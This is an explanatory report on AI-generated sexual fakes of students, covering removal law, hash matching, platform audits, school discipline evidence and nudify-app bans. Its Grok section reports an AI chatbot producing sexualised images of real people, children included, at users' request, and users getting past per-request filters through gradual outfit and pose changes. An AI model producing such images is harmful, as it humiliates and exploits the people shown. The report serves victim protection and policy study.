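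The Act doesn't cover all sexual fakes. Its definition of an intimate image, which Congress took from a 2022 law that lets people sue over images shared without their consent, requires nudity or sexual conduct. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, the chatbot built into X, had produced an image. In about 3% of them, Grok had sexualized a real person at a user's request. Of those, 60% involved making the person's clothing more revealing and 42% involved removing clothing or adding nudity. A fake of a classmate in lingerie could humiliate her, but the Act would give her no right to have it removed.

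The study's sample dates from after X announced limits on such edits, so the problem continued after the company's first attempt to fix it. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, but that share is a rough estimate because the method for distinguishing private people from public ones was right only 52% of the time.

A platform might also refuse to remove a crude or clearly labelled fake, because the Act defines a "digital forgery" as a picture that a reasonable person couldn't tell from an authentic one. The removal provision uses the wider term "intimate visual depiction", so the girl has a good argument for removal, but no court seems to have decided the point.

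The Act does not limit the removal duty to American companies, but a US agency would have difficulty making an anonymous operator abroad comply. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracks activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on three forums that host sexual fakes. In late April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Act, and within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after a service provider dropped it. The researchers used activity in the forums' other pornography sections to estimate how many fakes users would have posted without those two events. The actual numbers matched or exceeded the estimates on all three forums, and the researchers found no evidence of takedowns.

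The study ended months before the removal duty began, so it shows that the law's passage did not deter these users, but it doesn't show whether the duty works. On one forum, the increase began before the House vote, so the vote can't have caused all of it. That forum accepts only fakes of people with some public profile, so a classmate's picture is more likely to end up elsewhere. If a site ignores removal requests, the victim can ask a search engine to remove the page from its results. Google accepts such requests for explicit fakes. The picture stays online, but people who search for the victim's name are less likely to find it.

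### Matching copies by hash

Platforms can look for copies of a known picture without keeping the picture. Software converts the image into a hash, a short string of digits, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. An exact hash changes if a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files. A perceptual hash records the general pattern of light and dark, so similar-looking pictures get similar hashes. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook published in 2019, consists of 256 ones and zeros, and two pictures typically count as a match if no more than about 31 of them differ. A resaved or slightly smaller copy will usually match, but larger changes can prevent a match.

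Two free services collect hashes from the people in the pictures. Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), is for images of someone under 18. StopNCII, run by a British charity, is for adults. The user picks the image on her own phone or computer, which computes the hash and sends only that to the service. Participating platforms then check the hash against uploads to the parts of their services that they can read, and decide whether to remove a match. NCMEC's Take It Down is easy to confuse with TakeItDown.ftc.gov, which takes complaints but doesn't produce hashes. A request to NCMEC's service doesn't start the Act's 48-hour deadline.

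Facebook's *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019) describes an early emergency option for people who feared that someone would post a picture of them. They gave Facebook the picture in advance so that the company could block it. This required more trust than computing the hash on the user's device, which means that no company employee has to see the image.

Someone must have the image file to hash it. Hashing works well for a woman whose former partner threatens to post a photo that she also has. A girl whose classmate made a fake nude of her may know of it only from a friend's description. If she is under 18, the image she asks her friend to send may be child sexual abuse material under federal law. If the classmate sent her the picture himself, she can hash it at once, perhaps before anyone posts it.

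For other victims, the platform is often the first holder of the file willing to cooperate. Once it has removed a picture on request, it can compute the hash, and the FTC urges platforms to share hashes with NCMEC or StopNCII so that other companies can block the same image. Children in Britain can send the picture or a link to it to Report Remove, a service of the helpline Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. The foundation's analysts make the hash and ask for the picture's removal, so the child doesn't have to rely on a school or a platform to do this. But if the boy in the example stops on Saturday afternoon, only he can make a hash.

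### How platforms have responded to reports

The clearest measurement predates the Act. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X and reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity after three weeks. The University of Michigan School of Information, where lead author Qiwei Li is a doctoral student, also reports these results.

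The law is the most likely reason for the difference. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from copyright suits, while ignoring a report of intimate images had almost no legal consequence in 2024. The audit covered one platform and a small number of pictures, but 25 removals against none is too large a gap to attribute to chance.

Copyright was a poor substitute for a proper remedy. A girl owns the copyright in her selfie, so she can object to a fake that copies it, but she usually has no claim if a school photographer or a friend took the original picture. A copyright notice may also reveal her name to the person who posted the image.

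In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) studied how victims report such images. They noted that victims have to collect evidence and request removal on the same platform. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, the study's main finding was that reporting processes are often opaque, hostile and ineffective. That may explain why most of the deepfake victims in Thorn's survey had not reported the person responsible to a platform.

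Since the deadline, outsiders have mostly checked whether the forms exist. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three reviews of reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms between May 12 and 19, 2026. Its reporters had located reporting mechanisms by the deadline, but that doesn't show what happens after someone submits a report. Repeating the X experiment under the new law would test that, but apparently nobody has published such a test, so there is no good evidence yet that platforms are meeting the 48-hour limit for ordinary victims.

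### The risk of wrongful removal

Free-speech groups opposed the removal duty from the start. All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19* reports that EFF and more than 20 other organizations think the Act as written creates serious problems. The legal scholar Jess Miers accepts that these images do serious harm, but in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) she calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

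The main objection is that the law encourages platforms to delete whatever anyone complains about. A platform has 48 hours to act, may have thousands of requests, and can be fined if it wrongly keeps a picture up but is protected if it wrongly takes one down. It also can't tell from the picture alone whether the person agreed to its publication, as the Integrity Institute explains. Someone could therefore use the law to remove an adult performer's own work, a news photograph or sexual satire of a politician. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online, and critics took this as a sign of how officials might abuse it.

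US copyright law has two safeguards that Congress left out of this Act. A person whose post a platform removes can send a counter-notice to have it restored, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim can be sued for damages. People still misuse copyright notices to silence critics, so a system without either safeguard is likely to be misused at times.

Supporters of the deadline can reply that the X audit shows what happens without one. A request must also be signed and concern an intimate image of an identifiable person, so an ordinary political post doesn't qualify, and a platform that refuses an invalid request breaks no rule. Wrongly leaving an image up can also do more harm than wrongly removing one. Taking down a lawful picture for a week does some damage, but a fake nude of a 15-year-old that stays up for a week may reach her whole school.

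The reply is persuasive for fake nudes of classmates and colleagues, which have almost no value as expression and are rarely made with the consent of the person shown. It is weaker for real images of adults, where the dispute is often entirely about consent and a false request can cost a performer her income. Congress could reduce that risk by penalizing knowingly false requests and adding an appeal, while keeping the image offline until the appeal is decided.

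### Suspending the account

The Act requires a platform to remove the image but not to act against the person who posted it. Platforms decide whether to do so under their own terms of service. In the audit, X temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted the pictures reported for copyright but neither blocked nor warned the other accounts, according to heise online's *Study*.

Some companies also claim the power to punish users for what they do elsewhere. Snapchat's rules allow it to remove people it believes pose a danger to others "on or off" the service. In 2021 the streaming site Twitch announced that it would act on serious offences, including sexual assault, committed entirely off its service. These rules mostly concern violence, exploitation and organized hate. A company would have to interpret some of them broadly to ban a boy who made a fake nude with another company's software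 but never posted it.

A company can check its own logs, but to learn what a student did elsewhere, it has to rely on a court's finding, the police or someone's word, and an innocent student could lose his account over a false accusation. Waiting for outside proof is therefore sensible if the image was never on the platform, but if the student posted it there, the company already has all the evidence it needs.

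Suspending a boy's account stops him from reposting the picture there, but he can open another, as boys allegedly did in the Utah case. Deleting an account can also destroy evidence, so the girl's family should first ask the police to have the company preserve its records.

### Whether a school can ask for removal

The person in the picture or "an authorized person acting on behalf of such individual" can request its removal. Congress didn't define that phrase, but Orrick gives a minor's parent or guardian as an example. A principal therefore can't trigger the 48-hour removal deadline just because the picture shows one of her students, but the Act doesn't stop parents from authorizing her in writing. The FTC also accepts complaints about a platform from someone who has the victim's permission. A student who is 18 has to give that permission herself, as does a teacher or other employee whose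 employer offers to file for her.

It is usually better for the family to file the removal request with the school's help, because the platform will then reply to them directly and no staff member has to look for the picture. A counselor can sit with the girl while she fills in the form and give her the times and usernames that witnesses reported. If the school's lawyer worries that passing on a username would disclose another student's records under FERPA, a classmate who saw the post can give the girl the username instead.

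RAINN, which supports victims of sexual violence, tells people to save evidence as well as report the content. If the person shown is a minor, the family should note links, usernames and dates instead of copying the picture. They should do this before asking for removal, because the post may be gone within hours.

A school that can't reach the parents can still flag the post, since most platforms let any user do so. Facebook said in 2019 that anyone, not just the victim, could report an intimate image. Platforms don't have to act on such reports within 48 hours, but they may still act. If the picture shows a minor, the school can also report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which passes reports to the police and can alert the company hosting the file.

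## What prevents further cases

After a platform removes a picture, the boy who made it can make another, and a classmate can do the same. Schools, courts and legislators try to prevent this by punishing makers, teaching students and repairing relationships, or restricting access to the tools. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether any of these measures reduces AI-generated intimate images of classmates or colleagues. The evidence comes from trials on other kinds of misconduct and research on sites where people trade the tools, and it is uncertain how much of it applies to a boy using a phone at home.

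### Suspension

Suspended students tend to get into more trouble later, but that alone is little evidence that suspension is the cause, because schools mostly suspend students who were already likely to get into trouble.

The economists Andrew Bacher-Hicks, Stephen Billings and David Deming studied Charlotte, North Carolina, where officials redrew school boundaries in 2002. Children from the same neighbourhoods ended up in different middle schools, some of which suspended students far more readily than others. Children at a school one standard deviation stricter (roughly the gap between an average school and one stricter than five in six) had a 15 to 20% higher chance of arrest and imprisonment as adults. In 2021 the American Institutes for Research compared New York City students who had received shorter and longer suspensions. It found no sign that longer suspensions deterred later misbehaviour,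 and some sign that they made younger students behave worse.

Suspension may still help other students. The economists Nolan Pope and George Zuo found that after Los Angeles cut suspensions, test scores fell slightly and more teachers left. A girl whose classmate has circulated a fake nude of her may benefit from a few days without him, whatever the suspension does to his later behaviour. But suspension doesn't take away his phone, and if he made the picture at home, a week there gives him more time to make others.

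A school that imposes no consequences takes a risk too. The Lancaster boys reportedly went on making images for six months after the first tip, while the school kept the matter to itself. That is only one case, but it doesn't seem to support doing nothing.

### Prosecution or diversion

The evidence on juvenile court is better because it includes randomised trials. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues (2010) reviewed 29 of them for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews. Each trial randomly assigned young offenders to formal processing or to something milder, either release or referral to services such as counselling. Formal processing did not reduce reoffending and, on average, seems to have increased it slightly.

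David Wilson and colleagues (2018) reviewed evaluations of police diversion, also for the Campbell Collaboration. They estimated that if 50% of young people reoffended after the usual process, about 44% would reoffend after diversion. Elizabeth Cauffman and colleagues (2021) followed boys in California, Louisiana and Pennsylvania for five years after a first arrest. Boys who were formally processed had more new arrests and were more likely to end up in custody than similar boys whose cases were handled informally.

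Few of the young people in these studies had committed sexual offences, but court may have even less reoffending to prevent among those who have. The psychologist Michael Caldwell (2016) pooled records on 33,783 juveniles whom courts had found responsible for sexual offences. In the data since 2000, fewer than 3% had a new sexual offence on record after about five years. But that figure counts only recorded offences, and a boy can make fake nudes for years without anyone noticing. The diversion trials also dealt mainly with less serious offences, so they provide little evidence about cases like Lancaster.

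These trials compare what happens to young people after they are caught, so they can't show whether the prospect of court deters others. Criminologists who study deterrence, such as Daniel Nagin, generally find that the likelihood of getting caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. Someone who keeps an image on one phone is unlikely to be caught. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 on an anonymous forum where users make sexual fakes and swap the means of making them. When one user asked whether anyone had been arrested under the new US law, another replied that nobody had, and pointed out that people posted celebrity fakes every day. Federal prosecutors have since made arrests, but a 15-year-old may not have heard of them.

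### What teenagers think they are doing

More than 80% of teenagers in Thorn's survey said that a deepfake nude harms the person it shows, Banerji reported. The 9% who saw no harm mostly reasoned that the picture isn't real and causes no physical injury. Boys were somewhat more likely than girls to say that the harm depends on the context (7% versus 2% among 13- and 14-year-olds).

Teaching students only that "this hurts people" therefore tells most of them something they would already agree with. Makers surveyed by Thorn gave reasons such as curiosity, revenge and a dare, none of which requires believing that the picture is harmless. Asher Flynn and colleagues at Monash University in Australia interviewed ten people who had made or shared sexual deepfakes, along with 15 targets. Many of the makers understood that such abuse is harmful in general but played down what they had done, calling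 it a joke or blaming the technology.

Surveys provide less evidence about whether teenagers know that making or sharing the images can be a crime. The rules are complicated enough that many adults would also get them wrong. Schools have done little to inform students. In CDT's 2024 survey, fewer than one in five high-school students said their school had explained what a sexual deepfake is.

### Lessons, bystanders and warnings

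School programmes against cyberbullying reduce it slightly. Joshua Polanin and colleagues (2022) pooled 50 studies and found that the programmes reduced bullying others online by 0.18 of a standard deviation and being bullied online by 0.13. These estimates are based mostly on students' reports about themselves.

Trials on sexual harassment suggest that most of the effort may belong outside the classroom. In New York City, Bruce Taylor and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned middle-school classes to receive lessons, changes to the school building, both or neither. The building measures included posters, agreements requiring one student to keep away from another, and extra staff in places that students had marked on a map as unsafe. Six months later, those measures had reduced reported sexual harassment by roughly a quarter to a third, with or without the lessons, but the lessons alone had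 not reduced it.

In Kentucky, Ann Coker and colleagues (2017) tested a programme that trains popular students to step in when they see a risk of sexual violence. Students in schools with the programme reported committing 17 to 21% less sexual violence than those in comparison schools, but only in the third and fourth years of the study. A programme that a school begins after an incident is therefore unlikely to prevent another one that term.

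Bystander training is well suited to the group-chat stage, when any classmate who sees the image can object, refuse to forward it or tell an adult. It can't help while the image is being made, because there is no bystander then.

An on-screen warning could reach someone who is about to make an image. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues (2022) built a fake website that offered Australian men free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. About 60% of the men who saw no warning tried to go ahead, compared with around 40% of those who saw a message saying that sharing such images might be illegal. This is the closest trial to the problem because it measured what people did when they thought nobody was watching. But the men were 18 to 34, and the trial tested sharing images rather than making them. The operator of a nudify tool also has no reason to show such a message, though an app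 store, a search engine or a general image generator could.

No published trial seems to have tested a programme aimed at AI-generated intimate images. Tech & Learning's *AI Deepfake Explicit Images of Students* recommends a research-based guide from the Online Child Exploitation Prevention Initiative. The guide lists ten practices for prevention programmes and favours behavioural goals such as knowing how to get help. The advice is sensible and agrees with the trials above, but an evaluation would be needed to show that it prevents fake nudes.

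### Repairing the harm

Restorative practice brings together the person who did harm, the person harmed and sometimes others affected to agree on how to put things right. Some schools use it after an incident, and others also hold regular class discussions meant to prevent one.

Results from whole-school programmes are mixed. In Pittsburgh, Catherine Augustine and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2018) randomly chose which schools would adopt restorative practices. Days lost to suspension fell by 36% in those schools and 18% in the others, and teachers thought the school climate had improved. But suspensions did not fall in the middle grades, where test scores got worse. In a trial in 13 middle schools in Maine, Joie Acosta and colleagues (2019) found no overall effect on bullying or on how students felt about school. In England, Chris Bonell and colleagues (2018) tested a programme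 that combined restorative practice with lessons on social skills and a committee of staff and pupils. After three years, pupils in those schools reported slightly less bullying (an effect of 0.08 standard deviations) but no less aggression.

Restorative meetings have done better as an alternative to prosecution. In San Francisco, prosecutors offered randomly chosen teenagers facing felony charges a chance to meet the victim, or someone standing in for the victim, and carry out an agreement instead of going to court. Yotam Shem-Tov and colleagues (2024) found that this cut the rate of rearrest within six months by 19 percentage points, or 44%. The trial was small, and the charges were for crimes such as burglary and assault.

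It is hard to generalise from burglary to fake nudes. A burglary victim can often avoid ever seeing the burglar again, but a girl whose classmate faked a nude of her will still sit in class with him, and the picture may resurface long after he has apologised. Using a stand-in for the victim, as in San Francisco, could let him face the harm without requiring anything of her. That design seems more promising for these cases, though no one appears to have tested it in a trial.

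### Laws against the tools

Punishment, lessons and meetings all depend on people's choices. A law against nudify tools tries to remove one of the choices.

The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Under the ban, providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against producing such material, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). National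 market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

The ban is aimed at companies. Although the text mentions "use", the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a boy at home probably isn't covered. The ban also doesn't cover pictures that put someone in a bikini or underwear. National authorities will have the same trouble as the FTC with anonymous operators abroad. The ban has been in force for only three days, and there is no evidence yet on whether it prevents cases.

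American efforts are more scattered. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which together had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. A California law that took effect in January 2026 lets prosecutors take action against companies that knowingly keep providing services to such sites. Texas requires nudify tools to check that users are adults and that the person in the source picture is an adult who has consented. Pennycuick wrote in August 2026 that the Pennsylvania Senate was advancing a bill to keep nudification apps off online marketplaces.

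Checking users' ages would do little to protect the person in the picture. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. In one, in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used a commercial app to make nude images from ordinary photos of female classmates. The girls did not use the app, so restricting who could use it would not have given them a say. The researchers conclude that the tool itself has to refuse such requests or verify that the person shown has consented.

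*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, from training data and image models to app stores, search engines, advertising and payment processors, and compares them with federal law and 63 state laws. Several state laws punish whoever "creates" an image without making clear whether that means the user, the app or the company that built the model. A prosecutor might be able to charge a user but be unsure whether the same law covers the company that sold the image.

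App stores can act without waiting for a law. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified about 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photos. Apple then removed 28 of them and Google suspended others. Both companies already had rules against such apps, so the removals show how much enforcement depends on outside checks.

### Image generators after the Grok episode

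A ban on nudify apps would miss part of the problem, because general-purpose image generators can make similar images. In December 2025 xAI gave Grok, its chatbot on X, the ability to edit pictures. Users could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok posted the result publicly beneath her post. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X early in 2026.

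X first limited the feature to paying users. In January it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. After those changes, Fontana and colleagues found sexualised pictures in about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image. Earlier audits had found that more than half of the requests to edit pictures of people were attempts to undress them.

The limits probably helped, since the difference is so large, but the two figures measure different things. The audits counted requests about people, including any that Grok refused, while the later study counted finished pictures as a share of all image conversations. The remaining 3% did not decline over the five-week study. Users often got these pictures in small steps, asking for a different outfit, then a different pose, so a filter that checks each request separately can miss where the conversation is going.

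Grok was the most public example, but Ding and colleagues also cite reporting that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. Schools have reason to care about the safeguards in such products because students already have the products on their phones, often for homework, and don't have to look for a disreputable tool.

### Protecting the photo

People could in theory protect their own pictures before posting them. Several research teams have developed software that makes tiny, invisible changes to a photo's pixels, which are meant to make an AI edit fail. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test whether this stops nudification. It tested four protection methods on 648 computer-generated pictures of clothed adults who don't exist, so that the test harmed nobody.

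Each method received a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the edit produced no nudity. An unprotected photo scored 0.49 in the basic test because the edits sometimes failed anyway. One method scored 0.95, but only when the software had guessed exactly which part of the photo the attacker would alter. As the guess became less accurate, the method's score fell to 0.74, 0.46 and then 0.28. Two of the other methods did worse than no protection even when the guess was exact.

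The researchers tested the photos against a single, fairly old image model, and newer ones may behave differently. Even a perfect method would not protect most of the pictures that matter, such as those already online, yearbook portraits and photos friends take at parties. Schools shouldn't tell students that an app can make their photos safe.

### Whether users move elsewhere

Closing a tool achieves little if its users find another, and the record of site closures is discouraging. MrDeepfakes, which shut in May 2025, had opened about a week after Reddit banned its deepfake community in 2018. After MrDeepfakes closed, the requests section of one forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked received almost 3,300 more posts a week than they would otherwise have expected. In a sample of 1,000 requests there, 86% asked for a sexual fake, and requesters often described their targets as girlfriends,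 wives, coworkers or classmates. The forum had been offline for part of April, which makes its trend harder to interpret, but the data show no sign of a decline.

In May 2025, a large site for sharing AI models removed those built to imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that discussion of models and other resources on the forum they studied rose in July and August, then fell back. They suggest users may have been privately swapping what they could no longer download openly. They had no data from before the removal, so the rise could have had another cause.

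Open models make displacement easier, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it even if the site it came from shuts down or apps are banned. Cui and colleagues found that a single family of open models had produced about 42% of the images in their sample, and that another open model had produced two-thirds of the videos.

Medeiros and colleagues tracked promotion of 54 commercial nudify apps on a discussion site, where users earned credits by recruiting others. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms so that it could cancel those credits. Mentions of it dropped sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints. Some users moved to rival apps, but the drop suggests that much of the promotion depended on a small reward. Payment companies and app stores could remove such rewards for all these apps at once.

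The forum users in these studies are also a poor guide to teenagers. They are committed enough to teach one another to run models on their own computers, and many look down on commercial apps. Thorn's survey included only 24 makers, of whom 71% had found their tools through social media and 53% through a search engine. A boy who acts on a dare after seeing an advertisement may well give up if he sees no advertisement and finds no such app in the app store. Nobody has tested this, but it is the best reason to think that limits on tools would prevent more cases in schools than they have on forums. Repeating Thorn's survey in Europe and the United States over the next few years would be one way to find out.

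### The evidence side by side

| Strategy | Study | Design | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Bacher-Hicks and colleagues | Natural experiment with new school boundaries | About 26,000 students | 15–20% higher risk of adult arrest and imprisonment in stricter schools |
| Formal processing | Petrosino and colleagues | Review of 29 randomised trials | 7,304 juveniles | Slightly more reoffending, about 0.1 standard deviation |
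| Diversion | Wilson and colleagues | Review of 19 evaluations | Young people in contact with police | 44% reoffend, against 50% |
| Informal handling | Cauffman and colleagues | Matched comparison over five years | 1,216 boys | Fewer new arrests than after formal processing |
| Cyberbullying programmes | Polanin and colleagues | Review of 50 studies | 45,371 participants | Bullying others down 0.18 standard deviation, suffering it down 0.13 |
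| Building measures | Taylor and colleagues | Randomised trial | 30 middle schools | Roughly a quarter to a third less sexual harassment |
| Bystander training | Coker and colleagues | Randomised trial over five years | 26 high schools | 17–21% less sexual violence in years three and four |
| Warning message | Prichard and colleagues | Randomised online experiment | 528 men | About 40% went ahead, against 60% |
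| Restorative practice in schools | Augustine and colleagues | Randomised trial over two years | 44 schools | Suspension days down 36%, against 18% |
| Restorative practice with lessons | Bonell and colleagues | Randomised trial over three years | 40 schools | Bullying down 0.08 standard deviation |
| Restorative meeting instead of court | Shem-Tov and colleagues | Randomised trial | 143 teenagers | Rearrest down 19 percentage points |
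| Site closure and new law | Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro | Comparison with estimated trend | Three forums, 48 weeks | No lasting fall in posting |
| Photo protection | Qiwei and colleagues | Laboratory test | 648 synthetic adults | One method worked, under one condition |

The rows can't be ranked by size of effect because the researchers measured different things. The largest falls in harassment and sexual violence were in programmes evaluated through students' own reports, while the work on courts mostly used arrest records. The studies of tools have no equivalent of a control group of schools, so their weak results partly reflect weak evidence. The table does support the narrower claim that, where researchers compared harsher with milder treatment of young offenders, the harsher treatment did not prevent more offending.

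### What schools do now

Most schools respond to these images by punishing whoever they catch. In CDT's 2024 survey, about seven in ten teachers who knew of a student caught sharing a sexual deepfake said the school had expelled the student, suspended them for more than three days or referred them to the police. Far fewer said the school had helped the person in the picture get it taken down. Langreo (2024) reported in *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?* that CDT had concluded schools were falling short. CDT has since argued that punishment has crowded out prevention and support for victims.

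The survey supports part of that. Schools plainly do more to punish than to prevent, but they could have neglected prevention for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time or expertise. In September 2024, more than half of over 1,100 educators said their training on deepfakes was poor or that they had received none, according to Education Week (2024). Its research centre surveyed educators again in 2026, and in November Banerji reported that many still knew little about the risk. A teacher without training can still suspend a student, but will struggle to teach a lesson on fake nudes or help a girl file a removal request.

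Some principals are trying to do more, including two in Illinois whom Banerji (2026) interviewed for *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* after the state changed its bullying law. Daniel Krause of Willowbrook High School includes AI misuse in his back-to-school messages and explains why students should report it. Jeff Wardle of Buffalo Grove High School wants students to tell each other, "Hey, we don't do that here", which is close to what the Kentucky programme trained students to do. He has also prepared a presentation for parents on the new law and the apps students use. Telling parents about the apps makes sense, but naming them at a school assembly would advertise them to students.

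Explaining the rules may matter as much as having them. Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center told Hollingsworth that schools should update their policies on deepfakes and explain them better, so that students don't assume the staff are "completely oblivious". Kristin Woelfel of CDT hopes that students who know the police may become involved will be "less inclined to do it". The Australian experiment offers some support for this, but it tested a message shown at the moment of acting, and a policy read at the start of the school year is a weaker prompt.

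Reentry meetings are the part of Wardle's approach with the least evidence in these cases. He describes them as a way to restore some understanding of the damage, but gives no figures on what happens afterwards. The trials suggest that such meetings can reduce reoffending when both sides agree to take part, but they don't show that a meeting after sexual humiliation is good for the person humiliated.

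Support for victims may prevent cases, since adults rarely find out about an image unless someone reports it. In Thorn's survey, 16% of the young people who had been targeted did not seek help because they feared shame, blamed themselves or thought nobody would believe them. Woelfel said that the first reaction to a student's report "can be very consequential". If the adult who hears it is calm and knows what to do, the girl's friends will probably be more willing to report the next picture, and a boy thinking of making one has more reason to expect that someone will report it.
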